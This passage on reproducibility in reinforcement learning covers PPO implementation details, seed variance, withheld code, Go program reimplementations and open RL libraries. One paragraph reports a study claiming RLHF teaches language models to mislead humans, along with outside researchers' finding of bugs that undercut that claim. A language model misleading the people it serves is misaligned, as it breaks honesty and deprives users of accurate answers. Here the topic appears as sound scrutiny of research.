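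PPO programs protect the policy from this to some extent, because they usually rescale the advantages in each batch. This doesn't protect the value network, which has to predict the returns themselves. On Hopper, a good agent earns about 3 points per step. With later rewards discounted by 1% per step, the value network must predict about 300. Value clipping removes the incentive to move an estimate by more than 0.2 per batch. At that pace, an estimate would need about 1,500 batches to climb from 0 to 300, while a million-step run with 2,048 steps per batch has only 488. Clipping doesn't strictly enforce the limit, so estimates can rise faster than this, but 0.2 is clearly too small for returns of about 300.

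Reward scaling fixes the mismatch with three lines:

```
R = gamma * R + reward
stats.add(R)
reward = reward / stats.std()
```

The program keeps a running discounted sum of the rewards and divides each reward by the standard deviation of that sum. The value network then usually has to predict single-digit numbers, for which a clipping limit of 0.2 is reasonable. The additions therefore depend on one another, and a programmer who copies value clipping but misses reward scaling might well end up with a worse program than one who leaves out both.

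Initialization affects the start of training. If the random starting weights put z at 3, the paddle goes left 95% of the time before the agent has learned anything, and the agent rarely sees what happens on the right. OpenAI's program makes the starting weights of the policy's last layer very small. With weights a hundred times smaller, z would be 0.03 and the probability of going left about 51%, so the agent would try both sides about equally often. Annealing matters most near the end of training. The learning rate falls to zero, so a late batch of unusual episodes cannot do much damage to a good policy just before the final score is measured.

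The clip only affects samples whose ratio has left the allowed range, whereas reward scaling and the learning rate affect every update. They also affect how far the policy moves, which the clip is meant to control. Engstrom and colleagues tracked the KL divergence between successive policies on Humanoid. It kept rising in PPO-M, but in full PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell.

### The 37 details

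The nine additions are only part of the list. Shengyi Huang and colleagues tried to write down everything a programmer needs to match OpenAI's PPO program in *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022). The post begins with a fictional student who finds the PPO paper straightforward and soon has a program that can balance CartPole, but gets stuck when he tries Atari and MuJoCo.

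Thirteen of the details apply to every task. Nine more are for Atari games and nine for robot control. Five concern LSTMs, a type of network with a memory, and one covers games in which the agent makes several choices at once. Some are parts of the theory that the paper states only in general terms, and others are tiny. These four lines contain three of the thirteen core details:

```
policy_head = layer_init(Linear(64, n_actions), std=0.01)
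value_head  = layer_init(Linear(64, 1), std=1.0)
optimizer   = Adam(parameters, lr=2.5e-4, eps=1e-5)
adv         = (adv - adv.mean()) / adv.std()
```

The first two lines initialize the policy's output layer at a hundredth of the scale of the value network's. The third sets a constant that keeps Adam, the standard procedure for turning gradients into weight changes, from dividing by a number close to zero. OpenAI's value is a thousand times PyTorch's default of 1e-8, but the PPO paper does not mention it and the program has no option to change it. The last line rescales the advantages. OpenAI's program does this separately for each minibatch (a small portion of the batch), so the same action can get a slightly different advantage depending on which other samples are in its minibatch.

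Several Atari details change the game that the agent plays. The program repeats each action for four frames, shows the agent the last four images together, and replaces every reward with +1, 0 or −1. It treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode. It also presses the fire button at the start of games that wait for it. Huang and colleagues could not find anyone at OpenAI or DeepMind who knew where that step came from. The program also divides the pixel values by 255, and in their informal tests the first update went badly wrong without this.

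Huang and colleagues also copied what they considered mistakes, because correcting them would have made their program a poorer match for OpenAI's. Many tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, even if the agent is doing well. A program should then estimate the rewards the agent would have earned if the task had continued. OpenAI's program does not, so Huang and colleagues left that flaw in theirs. They kept value clipping for the same reason.

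A self-contained program with only the core details came to 322 lines, the Atari version to 339 and the robot version to 331. The clipped objective accounts for just a few of those lines, and a programmer working from the paper alone would have to guess many of the rest.

Not all 37 details improve the score. Andrychowicz and colleagues (2020) ran over 250,000 experiments on such choices in five simulated-robot tasks, and the ICLR Blog Track post reports their findings on many of the 37. Normalizing the observations and starting with a policy whose actions are centered on zero both helped a lot. Annealing the learning rate helped a little in four of the five tasks. Rescaling the advantages per minibatch made hardly any difference, and value clipping lowered performance. The clipped objective itself beat the plain policy gradient and several newer alternatives in most tasks. This is consistent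 with Engstrom and colleagues' results, since they mainly compared the clip with TRPO, which also limits how far the policy moves. Having some such limit seems to matter more than which one a program uses.

These verdicts all come from robot tasks. Nobody should assume that they carry over to Atari, let alone to language models.

### The official program changes too

Even a programmer who decides to copy the official code has to choose which official code. OpenAI published its PPO program in July 2017 as part of Baselines. In November 2017 it added a rewritten version, ppo2, which it kept revising until January 2020. Huang and colleagues collected the scores of three versions:

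| Version | Breakout | Pong | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, 2017 paper | 274.8 | 20.7 | 1,590 |
| ppo2, October 2018 | 114.3 | 13.7 | 1,299 |
| ppo2, January 2020 | 409.3 | 20.6 | 2,628 |

The three numbers in the Breakout column may not be directly comparable. Schulman and colleagues computed the 274.8 as the average over the last 100 episodes after 10 million steps, with three seeds. The 114.3 is the average return at 10 million steps, according to Tianshou's *Benchmark*, the documentation page of another RL library, so these two are nearly the same measure. Huang and colleagues got the 409.3 by running the final version with three seeds, but they do not say which part of training the average covers.

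The fall from 275 to 114 therefore looks real, especially as the scores on Pong and BeamRider fell too. The rise to 409 is probably mostly real, since a different averaging window would hardly multiply a score by 3.6, but its exact size is uncertain. The three versions differed much less on the robot tasks. On Hopper, for example, they scored about 2,250, 2,316 and 2,449.

It is not clear which revisions caused the changes, but there are some candidates. In the 2017 paper, the algorithm goes through each batch of Atari data three times, and ε falls gradually from 0.1 to 0. With the final version's default settings, it goes through the data four times, and ε stays at 0.1. The final version also plays as many games in parallel as the computer has processors. Since it takes 128 steps from each game, a machine with 8 processors trains on batches of 1,024 steps and one with 32 trains on batches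 of 4,096. Two people could therefore run the same code with the same settings but train on batches of different sizes. Huang and colleagues fixed the number of parallel games at eight, as in the paper.

They also suggest a rule of thumb for judging a PPO program found online: it should reach about 400 on Breakout. The PPO paper's own score of 275 would fail this test. The official program later reached 409, so anyone reproducing PPO on Breakout has to decide which of the two scores to aim for.

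A careful reimplementation can come close to the scores of the final Baselines version. CleanRL's PPO programs follow the 37 details, and the library's page *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)* compares them with that version. On Breakout, CleanRL scores 416 ± 44 and Baselines 407 ± 32, and on Pong their scores are almost identical. The evidence is weaker for the robot tasks, where CleanRL's scores are 5% to 15% lower and the spreads are very wide. On Hopper, for example, CleanRL scores 2,231 ± 657 and Baselines 2,519 ± 850. With spreads this wide, the programs may be equivalent or CleanRL's may be somewhat worse.

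The tests also change over time, so an unchanged program would score lower today than it did in 2017. Newer versions of the Atari environments repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever it chooses, which prevents it from succeeding by memorizing a sequence of moves. According to *Atari Benchmark*, part of the documentation for another library, SLM Lab, users should expect scores 10% to 40% lower than on older benchmarks because of this and other changes.

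### More seeds, intervals and side-by-side checks

More runs reduce the uncertainty caused by seed variance, but they take a lot of compute. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes 20 runs instead of five.

Researchers can at least show how uncertain a result is. Henderson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which needs no further training. A program draws five scores at random from the five it has, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. For PPO on HalfCheetah, the average was 3,043 and the range was 1,920 to 4,165. For TRPO on Hopper, the average was 2,965 and the range was much narrower, from 2,854 to 3,076.

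On Walker2d, ACKTR scored 44% higher than DDPG, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%, so the data hardly show which method is better.

Power analysis, a related method, helps to decide whether five runs are enough. The researchers multiplied all of an algorithm's scores by 1.25 and used the bootstrap to estimate how often a test would detect the improvement. Five runs were enough for TRPO on Hopper, but often too few for less stable combinations of algorithm and task. The bootstrap can only resample the runs it is given, however. If an algorithm fails completely in one run out of ten, five runs will miss the failure more often than not, and the confidence interval will then be misleadingly narrow.

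A fair comparison also needs the same measure for each program. Some papers report the best average reached at any point in training, which is never lower than the final average. When Henderson and colleagues ran rllab's TRPO on HalfCheetah, the average return was 3,576 and the maximum was 5,197. Tianshou compares its maxima with final averages from Baselines, but it calls this unfair and warns readers not to use the table to rank the programs.

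Practice has improved unevenly since 2017. Engstrom and colleagues trained 80 agents per score, and Lu and colleagues in 2022 and de Oliveira and colleagues in 2025 used ten seeds. But Li and colleagues still used three seeds for their final scores in 2026, and SLM Lab uses four. These few examples are not a survey of the field. *DAPO* averages each AIME score over 32 passes, which reduces the noise in one trained model's answers but doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out.

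The ICLR Blog Track post lists Tianshou's PPO at about 400 on Breakout, from a single seed. Tianshou's own page gives 283 ± 74 from ten seeds, even though it uses the maximum, which is a more generous measure. The library may have changed between the two results, but a lucky seed would explain the difference just as well.

Running more seeds does not remove differences between programs. A hundred runs of Baselines TRPO on HalfCheetah would measure its score precisely, but that program does badly at the task, so a new method would still beat it too easily. Henderson and colleagues therefore advise anyone who reimplements an older method for comparison to check first that their version matches the original program's results, and to publish all the hyperparameters and details.

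Huang and colleagues find the cause of mismatched results by giving both programs the same seed and comparing them step by step, first the observations, then the actions, then the value estimates. The first number that differs shows where to look, and they found a bug in their own code this way. This comparison is possible only if the original code is public and still runs, and about 80% of the projects they tried with one common type of installation failed to run. Any PPO program can also be checked with a single line of code. If any ratio of new to old action probabilities differs from 1 in the first minibatch after new data arrives, the program has a bug.

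## How much does it slow others when the authors withhold their code?

Huang and colleagues could check their PPO program step by step against the official code. A programmer who has only the paper can see that a score is too low, but can't make that comparison. To measure how much time is lost this way, a researcher would have to give the same papers to two groups of equally skilled programmers and show the code to only one group. The actual evidence is rougher, and some of the best comes from two people who kept good records.

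### Eight months on one paper

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Matthew Rahtz (2018) describes how he reproduced a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. In their method, a person compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behavior, and a second network learns to predict these preferences. The agent trains on the rewards this network predicts, without access to the environment's own reward.

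Rahtz planned to spend three months on the project in his spare time, which he considered a pessimistic estimate, but it took about eight. Part of the overrun came from other things in his life, but he also recorded his hours, and getting the program to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. He spent about $850 renting computers for 442 GPU hours and 7,700 CPU core-hours, and he also used his university's cluster.

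The bug that delayed Rahtz most concerned normalization. The program feeds images to both the policy and the network that predicts rewards, and he had forgotten to normalize them for the reward network. That network still predicted preferences accurately, so he spent a couple of months looking elsewhere. Then he replaced the images with the difference between successive frames, and training improved far more than he expected. Subtracting frames removes the static background, which made him suspect the scale of the inputs.

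Another bug concerned dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The two clips in a pair go through two copies of the same network, so the same parts should be off in both, but Rahtz's program switched off different ones. When he corrected this, training stopped working altogether, even though the reward network seemed as accurate as before. Near the end of the project, he reran a simple task in which a dot has to move to the center of a square. The settings he had thought were fine worked in only one run out of three.

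The normalization and dropout bugs were mistakes in Rahtz's own program, so the lack of official code doesn't explain all of the delay. But with a working program, he could have compared its reward network inputs with his own and would probably have found the normalization bug in days. Official code would not have eliminated failures from unlucky seeds, though better settings might have made them rarer.

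Rahtz concluded that the project had improved his engineering much more than his research. After eight months of implementing someone else's ideas, he still thought that coming up with good ones was the much harder part of research.

### 255 papers without the authors' code

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports Raff's attempts between 2012 and 2017 to implement the methods in 255 machine learning papers without looking at their authors' code. He excluded any paper whose code he saw before he had succeeded. He generally counted an attempt as a success if his program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims, and by this standard he succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

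Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, later worked out how long 90 of these successes had taken. The median was 53.5 days, but a few attempts took years, the longest four and a half, which raised the mean to 218.8 days. These are calendar days, and he was often working on other things. Rahtz's eight months are close to Raff's mean but far above his median.

If the authors' code had made each of these 90 reimplementations instant, it would have saved about two months on a typical paper. The real saving would be smaller, since understanding and running someone else's program also takes time. But this estimate leaves out the 93 papers that Raff never managed to reproduce, where he might have succeeded with the code.

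Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and checked which ones went with success:

| Feature of the paper | Relation to success |
|---|---|
| Needed few readings before he had a full program | much more likely |
| Stated its hyperparameters | more likely |
| Had more tables per page | more likely |
| Had more equations per page | less likely |
| Needed a long program | less likely |
| Needed a computer cluster | he never succeeded |
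| Year of publication | no clear relation |
| Authors had released their code | no clear relation |

Of all the properties of the papers themselves, the number of readings, which Raff calls readability, was the most strongly related to how hard a paper was to implement. But programmers reread a paper more when it is hard to implement, so a low readability score is partly a result of the difficulty it is supposed to explain.

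The last row of the table means that papers whose authors released code were not clearly easier to implement from the text alone. Raff never looked at the code, so the result doesn't imply that code is useless to someone reproducing a paper.

Code would have solved most of the problems that Raff remembers. Some papers left out a step of the algorithm or a hyperparameter, or used ambiguous notation. Others gave a loss function but not its gradient, and the gradient he derived did not produce matching results. A working program has to settle all of these details, either in the authors' own code or through a framework that computes the gradient.

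One person made all of the attempts. He often chose standard methods for a software library he was writing, and some of them had lecture notes available. Few programmers would have his experience, so 63.5% may be too high for other people. It may also be too high for reinforcement learning, where unlucky random seeds can make a correct program look broken.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) tested this more directly by trying to replicate published results. It succeeded with six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of 15 that shared data alone, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026). With so few papers, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 49% to 97% with code and from 15% to 58% without. Authors who share their code may also be more careful in general, which could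 explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is large enough that code probably helps quite a lot.

### How many papers come with code

Conferences have tried to get more authors to publish their programs. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, describe what NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, did in 2019. It introduced a policy on code and a checklist of details that authors should report. It also ran a challenge in which volunteers, many of them students on university courses, tried to reproduce accepted papers. The policy had no penalty for authors who kept their code private:

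| Conference | What it asked of authors | Code at submission | Code with final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | may submit code | not given | under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | highly encouraged to submit code | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | expected, but not required, to submit code | 40% | 74.4% |

The policy may have contributed to the rise in code sharing at NeurIPS, but ICML rose most of the way to the same level with a more weakly worded policy. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to look for links to code in conference papers from 2014 to 2024. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with such a link rose by about 5.0 percentage points a year before the 2019 program and about 4.9 a year afterwards. They found no sign that checklists sped up the reporting of details in general, except that descriptions of hardware became much more common at NeurIPS.

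Across the five conferences in their study, the share of empirical papers with a link to code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, but a link doesn't guarantee that the code is there. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, followed the links for papers at five leading conferences in machine learning and computer vision, and used a language model to check whether the repositories contained any code. In 2025, 8,432 of 18,029 accepted papers (47%) had usable links to training or test code. Only 39% had training code, which someone reproducing a reinforcement learning result needs most, and 20% had trained weights.

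Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a "marked decline" in code sharing in 2025 at all five conferences, but the decline in their own tables is milder. At the four conferences held every year, the share of papers with code was 39% in 2021, 48.4% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025, and at ICML it rose slightly in the last year. The exception is ICCV, a vision conference held every other year, where the share fell from 48% in 2023 to 41% in 2025. Their method also counts a paper as having no code if the repository could not be downloaded, and some researchers who published in late 2025 may have been slow to upload theirs. It seems fairer to conclude that code sharing has stopped growing.

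### AlphaGo Zero and its reimplementations

Raff had access to a computer cluster but did not reproduce any paper that needed one. Programs that play Go show why hardware can matter as much as code, because several groups copied the same method with very different resources.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in October 2017, learns Go by playing against itself. Given a position, its network assigns each move a probability and predicts who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses the network to explore possible continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to predict the search's move choices and the winner of the game. With the improved network, the search finds still better moves, and the cycle repeats.

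*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and shogi as well as Go. It won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. DeepMind did not release the training code or the trained networks for these programs.

Others had to write the code themselves and also repeat the training:

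| Program | Who trained it | Computing time | Strength in Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (December 2017) | DeepMind | about 41 TPU-years | beat three-day AlphaGo Zero 60 to 40 |
| Leela Zero | volunteers | donated GPU time over several years | later lost to KataGo |
| ELF OpenGo (paper in May 2019) | Facebook | about 74 GPU-years | beat professional players |
| KataGo (paper in February 2019) | David Wu | about 1.4 GPU-years | beat ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero |

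The computing times come from *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). A TPU is Google's own chip for neural networks, so the AlphaZero figure is not directly comparable with the others.

Facebook had the hardware to train its final network in about two weeks, using 2,000 GPUs. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that the program, ELF OpenGo, reached a superhuman level. The paper on ELF OpenGo came out 19 months after AlphaGo Zero's, but the program must have worked earlier, since part of that time went into writing up the results and waiting for publication. Pineau and colleagues cite ELF OpenGo as evidence that others reproduced DeepMind's Go work within months or even weeks. Whichever figure is closer, the final training run explains only two weeks of the delay. The rest went into writing and debugging the program, earlier runs, and waiting for people or machines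 to become available. DeepMind's code could have shortened the writing and debugging, but not the wait for people or machines.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that Leela Zero came without trained weights and that a community of volunteers set out to compute them. If their run had needed as much computing as Facebook's, 100 GPUs running day and night would have taken about nine months. DeepMind's code would not have shortened that time, but the trained weights would have, since anyone who downloads them can use the finished network without repeating the training.

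A company with thousands of GPUs was therefore delayed mainly by the missing code, since it had to work out and debug the details itself. Volunteers who had working code still needed years to train their model because they lacked the hardware.

Wu later changed the method in KataGo so that training needed far less hardware. He trained it on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, and it surpassed ELF OpenGo's final network, which Facebook would have needed about 2.7 years to train on the same 27 GPUs.

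One of Wu's changes was to vary how much KataGo searches before each move. A thorough search produces good moves for the network to imitate, but it leaves time for fewer games, and each game provides only one result for learning to predict the winner. At the start of training, KataGo did a full search of 600 steps on a quarter of its moves and a quick search of 100 steps on the rest, an average of 225. For the same total amount of search, it could play about 2.7 times as many games as with full searches on every move. It learned to imitate moves only from the full searches, so it had about a third fewer of those examples, but Wu found in experiments that the trade was worthwhile.

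Another change gives the network more to learn from each game. KataGo predicts which player will own each point on the board at the end, as well as who will win. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the error is largest in that corner. A network that predicts only the winner is trained on the result alone, which doesn't show which part of the board was responsible.

KataGo also borrowed Leela Zero's practice of starting with a small network and enlarging it during training. Wu published his code and networks, and reports that several people used the code to train programs to strong amateur level within days on a single GPU. So open code from people reimplementing AlphaZero eventually reduced the hardware needed to train a strong Go program, which DeepMind's own code would not have done.

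None of these groups could test directly whether they had matched the published result, because DeepMind had not released AlphaZero for them to play against. Facebook and Wu clearly reimplemented the method and built extremely strong players, but it is harder to say whether they reproduced AlphaZero's strength.

### What the code leaves out

Some know-how, called tacit knowledge, never gets into a paper because the people who have it don't think to write it down or don't realize they are using it. In 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins described his study of laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser. None of them succeeded from written sources alone. The successful ones had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though contact didn't guarantee success.

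For his study, Raff sent the authors questions about 50 of the papers he tried to reproduce. When an author replied, he reproduced the paper in 22 of 26 cases, and when nobody did, he succeeded in only one of 24. He seems to have written mainly about papers that were giving him trouble, since he succeeded with 46% of these 50 papers and 68% of the others. The effect of a reply is probably smaller than the difference in success rates because, as Pineau and colleagues point out, authors who know that their results hold up may be more willing to help. Even so, it is the largest difference in his data, and it comes from cases where someone had already read the paper carefully and got stuck.

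Code should be able to replace more of this contact than a laser diagram can. A laboratory with a diagram still has to build the laser, but a programmer with the code has an exact copy of the program, including details the authors never thought to mention. These can include details whose origin people have forgotten, such as the press of the fire button in OpenAI's PPO program.

A program doesn't record why its authors chose a setting, though, or which other settings failed. Reading the program also doesn't teach a programmer to recognize a run that is going wrong. Rahtz learned by experience that policy entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are, was a much more sensitive sign of progress than the reward per episode.

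People who have the code therefore still have questions. *ReproRepo* (2026) examined the public question pages of GitHub repositories and collected 7,553 reports of problems with reproducing results. The reports concerned 1,149 of 12,686 papers, or about 9%. The code for the other 91% did not necessarily run smoothly, since much of it may have had few users or none. Unlike in the case of Collins's laser, a programmer can now ask the authors in public, and one answer can help everyone who later gets stuck at the same point.

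Released code also lets others find mistakes. A 2025 conference paper reported that training on human feedback could teach language models to mislead people. Outside researchers examined its code and reported what they describe as major bugs in the training setup in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* After fixing the bugs for one of the experiments, they no longer found evidence for the paper's claim. Without the code, someone who failed to reproduce the result would have had trouble telling whether the error was in their own program or the original.

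### What companies keep to themselves

Companies may withhold code so that competitors can't use it. Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that this justifies publishing a paper without the code. They argue that if the paper contains enough information for others to reimplement the method, withholding the code gains the company only a little time, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value.

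The argument works for a method like GRPO, whose core a programmer can write in an afternoon, but it is less convincing for methods that are hard to get right. Raff took four and a half years to reproduce one paper. That paper evidently contained enough information, but a company would welcome a lead that long. Even two months, Raff's median reproduction time, could be a valuable lead in a fast-moving market.

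A company can also withhold the paper itself, and there is some evidence that this has become more common. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. They suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products as AI research has become more profitable. But the total number of papers was growing quickly, so the number of industry papers may not have fallen. The count also treats a university paper with one industry co-author the same as a paper written entirely by a leading lab's team, and it ends in 2024.

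Since 2018, the industry papers that still appear have generally reported more of the details needed for reproduction than purely academic papers. This could be because companies choose to publish the work they don't mind sharing. If so, figures on code release will look good even while the most valuable methods stay private, because those figures cover only published work.

Outsiders still have ways to learn about such a method. They can hire someone who worked on it, who can share the know-how as well as the formulas, as far as their contract allows. A technical report that leaves out the recipe may still contain clues about what the training data looked like or which approaches failed. If the company sells access to the model, others can study its answers or use them as training data, although this doesn't reveal the algorithm behind it.

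Researchers can learn from a model's release even when its code is withheld, because much of the effort of designing an algorithm goes into ideas that turn out not to work. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it did not disclose how it had trained the model, but competitors then knew that such a model was possible and could search for a method with much more confidence.

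## What do open libraries contribute, and do they speed the spread of methods?

The core of PPO fits in a few lines of code largely because it relies on other people's software. A framework such as PyTorch computes the gradients and runs the arithmetic on the available hardware, and an RL library may supply the whole algorithm. Code that authors release with one paper mainly helps people reproduce that paper's results. A framework or library serves many projects, so it can save far more work, but a mistake in it can also affect far more results.

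### From the PPO formula to a gradient

In PyTorch, the clipped objective takes three lines, and learning from it takes two more:

```
ratio   = torch.exp(new_logp - old_logp)
clipped = torch.clamp(ratio, 0.8, 1.2)
loss    = -torch.min(ratio * adv, clipped * adv).mean()
loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
```

Here new_logp and old_logp are the logarithms of the probabilities that the new and old policies give to each action, so exp turns their difference into the ratio. The minus sign is there because frameworks minimize a loss rather than maximize an objective. The fourth line computes the gradient, and the fifth uses it to change the weights. (A full program also clears the previous gradient before each step.)

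The fourth line saves the programmer the most work. While the first three lines run, PyTorch records every operation and its inputs in a computation graph. The graph's nodes are operations such as exp and min, and the arrays of numbers that pass between them are called tensors. Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016), in *TensorFlow*, describe how Google's framework gets a gradient from such a graph by automatic differentiation. The framework has a rule for the derivative of each operation. It finds every path from the loss back to the weights, multiplies the derivatives along each path, as the chain rule requires, and adds up the products.

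In the paddle game, one update raised z from 0 to 0.1, which made the probability of going left about 0.525. The ratio is then 1.05, and with an advantage of 2 the loss is −2.1. To get the gradient, the framework works backwards:

| Step back | Derivative of this step | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| from the loss to ratio × A | −1 | −1 |
| from ratio × A to the ratio | 2 | −2 |
| from the ratio to the log-probability | 1.05 | −2.1 |
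| from the log-probability to z | 0.475 | about −1 |

With a step size of 0.1, z rises from 0.1 to about 0.2. If further steps raise the ratio to 1.5, the minimum is the clipped term. The output of clamp stays at 1.2 whether its input is 1.5 or 1.51, so its derivative is zero, which makes the product zero too. The programmer doesn't need to write a separate rule for when to stop.

A CartPole policy with two layers of 64 units has 4,610 weights, and automatic differentiation computes the derivatives for all of them in a single backward pass. Without it, the programmer has to derive the formulas for each layer, code them separately from the loss, and redo the work whenever the loss changes. Raff got stuck at this step on some of his papers.

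Before TensorFlow, Theano let researchers write a model as a graph and generated fast training code from it. But Google's earlier system, DistBelief, made some changes very hard. Abadi and colleagues give the example of Momentum, an update rule that adds up past gradients so that the weights keep moving in a consistent direction. To implement it in DistBelief, they had to modify C++ code in the part of the system that stores the weights, which most of their users could not have done. In TensorFlow, users built Momentum, Adam and several other update rules themselves out of ordinary operations.

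A framework also handles hardware details for its users. TensorFlow keeps different versions of an operation for different processors, assigns operations to processors, and adds the steps that send data between them. In a 2016 benchmark, one training step of the image classifier AlexNet took 324 milliseconds in the older framework Caffe and 81 in both Torch and TensorFlow. These two were equally fast because both relied on cuDNN, Nvidia's library of GPU routines. Hand-written code could still be faster, though few reinforcement learning researchers could have written it. Neon, a framework with routines hand-optimized in assembly language, took 320 milliseconds on a larger network for which TensorFlow needed 540.

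Automatic differentiation gives the correct gradient of whatever loss the programmer wrote, even if it is the wrong loss. OpenAI (2017) describes an example from DQN. The original paper reports that clipping "the error term" to between −1 and 1 helped, meaning that the gradient should be clipped. If a prediction is off by 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is 3 and should be clipped to 1. A programmer who instead clips the error inside the loss gets a gradient of zero, because small changes to the prediction no longer affect the clipped value, so the agent learns nothing from its worst predictions. At least one public DQN program made this mistake and performed poorly as a result, and no framework would have given an error message.

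### Shared tasks and reference programs

Besides a framework, researchers need tasks for the agent. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced a collection of tasks with a common interface, plus a website with scoreboards. A program calls `reset` to start an episode and `step` to take an action and receive the next observation and reward. With ten algorithms and 50 tasks, researchers can connect each one to the shared interface once, which takes 60 connections, instead of writing up to 500, one for each pair of algorithm and task. That November, *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment* (2016) already described Gym as very popular.

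Gymnasium is the maintained successor to Gym. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium* that each task has a version number, which programmers should raise whenever they change how the task behaves. Tasks can still change, but the version numbers make the changes visible and let researchers report exactly which version they used.

OpenAI started Baselines in May 2017 to provide reference programs, so that new methods would not look good merely because the older method in the comparison was broken. Its researchers had found that six of ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms had subtle bugs, each confirmed by the program's author. Some bugs were mild, but others made the reported scores too high. OpenAI's programmers made mistakes too. Their DQN agent did badly at Seaquest, an underwater game, until they noticed that they had given green the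 wrong weight when converting the screen to grayscale, which made the fish disappear.

A complete reference program helps researchers reproduce a result, but it can be hard to modify. In *Open sourcing TRFL*, Hessel, Martic and colleagues (2018) therefore released a library of tested parts, mostly loss functions, that DeepMind had used in many of its agents. A researcher can combine one paper's loss with another paper's way of collecting data without writing either from scratch. But TRFL can't prevent all the problems described in the previous sections, because a correct loss function may still receive rewards on the wrong scale.

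*Introducing a New Framework for Flexible and Reproducible Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro and Bellemare, 2018) presents Google's Dopamine, a much narrower library. It has about 15 files and four agents, all related to DQN, and runs only Atari games, but it is small enough for a researcher to read in full. Google also published the trained networks and training data for 60 games, so anyone with a new idea could compare it with the old methods without retraining them.

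Other libraries aim to cover many methods and keep them working. According to *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022), TF-Agents provides algorithms for TensorFlow users. RLlib, from a laboratory at Berkeley, spreads training over many machines. According to Lorica's *Introducing RLlib* (2018), its developers could express the main algorithm of AlphaGo Zero in about 70 lines of pseudocode only three months after DeepMind's paper. Facebook had to do far more work to produce a strong player with that algorithm. Stable-Baselines3 builds on OpenAI's Baselines. According to the paper *Stable-Baselines3*, its developers compared their programs with reference code, and automated tests cover 95% of their own code. The comparison is probably better evidence that the programs are correct, because a test can run a line of code without revealing that the line computes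 the wrong thing.

### One file or many modules

Most of these libraries are modular, with several algorithms sharing the same files. One file might contain the networks, another the code that collects data and a third the update. This avoids repeating code, but it scatters the implementation details that make so much difference to PPO. Huang, Dossa and colleagues (2021) estimate in *CleanRL* that to follow one algorithm in other libraries, a researcher has to understand 7 to 15 files, and sometimes thousands of lines of code.

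CleanRL puts each algorithm in a single file. Its PPO program for Atari has 337 lines, including the game settings, and matches Stable-Baselines3's score on Breakout. A reader can compare it with the version for simple tasks and see that about 30 lines differ. Those lines contain the nine details specific to Atari.

CleanRL's design helps most when someone wants to change the algorithm. In many strategy games, most actions are illegal at any moment, so programmers use masking, which sets the probability of those actions to zero. Huang and colleagues put this at about 40 lines of code in CleanRL and more than 600 in a modular library, where the programmer must also change the functions that connect the modules and keep them general enough for other algorithms. These are the designers' own figures for a case that suits their library, but masking plausibly does take less code in CleanRL.

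Single-file implementations duplicate code. About 290 lines are the same in the basic and Atari versions of PPO, so anyone who finds a bug in them has to fix it in both, and in the version for robots too. In a modular library, they would only have to fix it once. A modular library is therefore better for someone who wants to apply PPO to a new problem without reading its code, while a researcher who wants to invent a variant will probably get further with a single file.

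Others have copied the single-file design as well as the code. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists PureJaxRL, which uses the design in JAX, and CORL, which uses it for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data without acting. CORL and CleanRL also publish logs of their final runs, so a programmer whose score is too low can check where their learning curve starts to differ from the published one.

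### From TensorFlow to PyTorch and JAX

Baselines, Dopamine and TRFL all used TensorFlow, but a new library today would be more likely to use PyTorch or JAX:

| RL library | Date | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | 2017 | TensorFlow |
| RLlib | January 2018 or shortly before | TensorFlow and PyTorch |
| Dopamine | August 2018 | TensorFlow |
| TRFL | October 2018 | TensorFlow |
| Stable-Baselines3 | paper in 2021 | PyTorch |
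| CleanRL | paper in 2021 | PyTorch, later also JAX |

The same shift happened across machine learning. *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) studied it through interviews with 23 practitioners. In a summary of that work, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell recall that several frameworks had large shares of users in 2016. By June 2022, PyTorch accounted for 62% of the public implementations of papers on Papers with Code, TensorFlow for 7% and JAX for 1%. They suspect the JAX figure was too low, since DeepMind had publicly adopted JAX.

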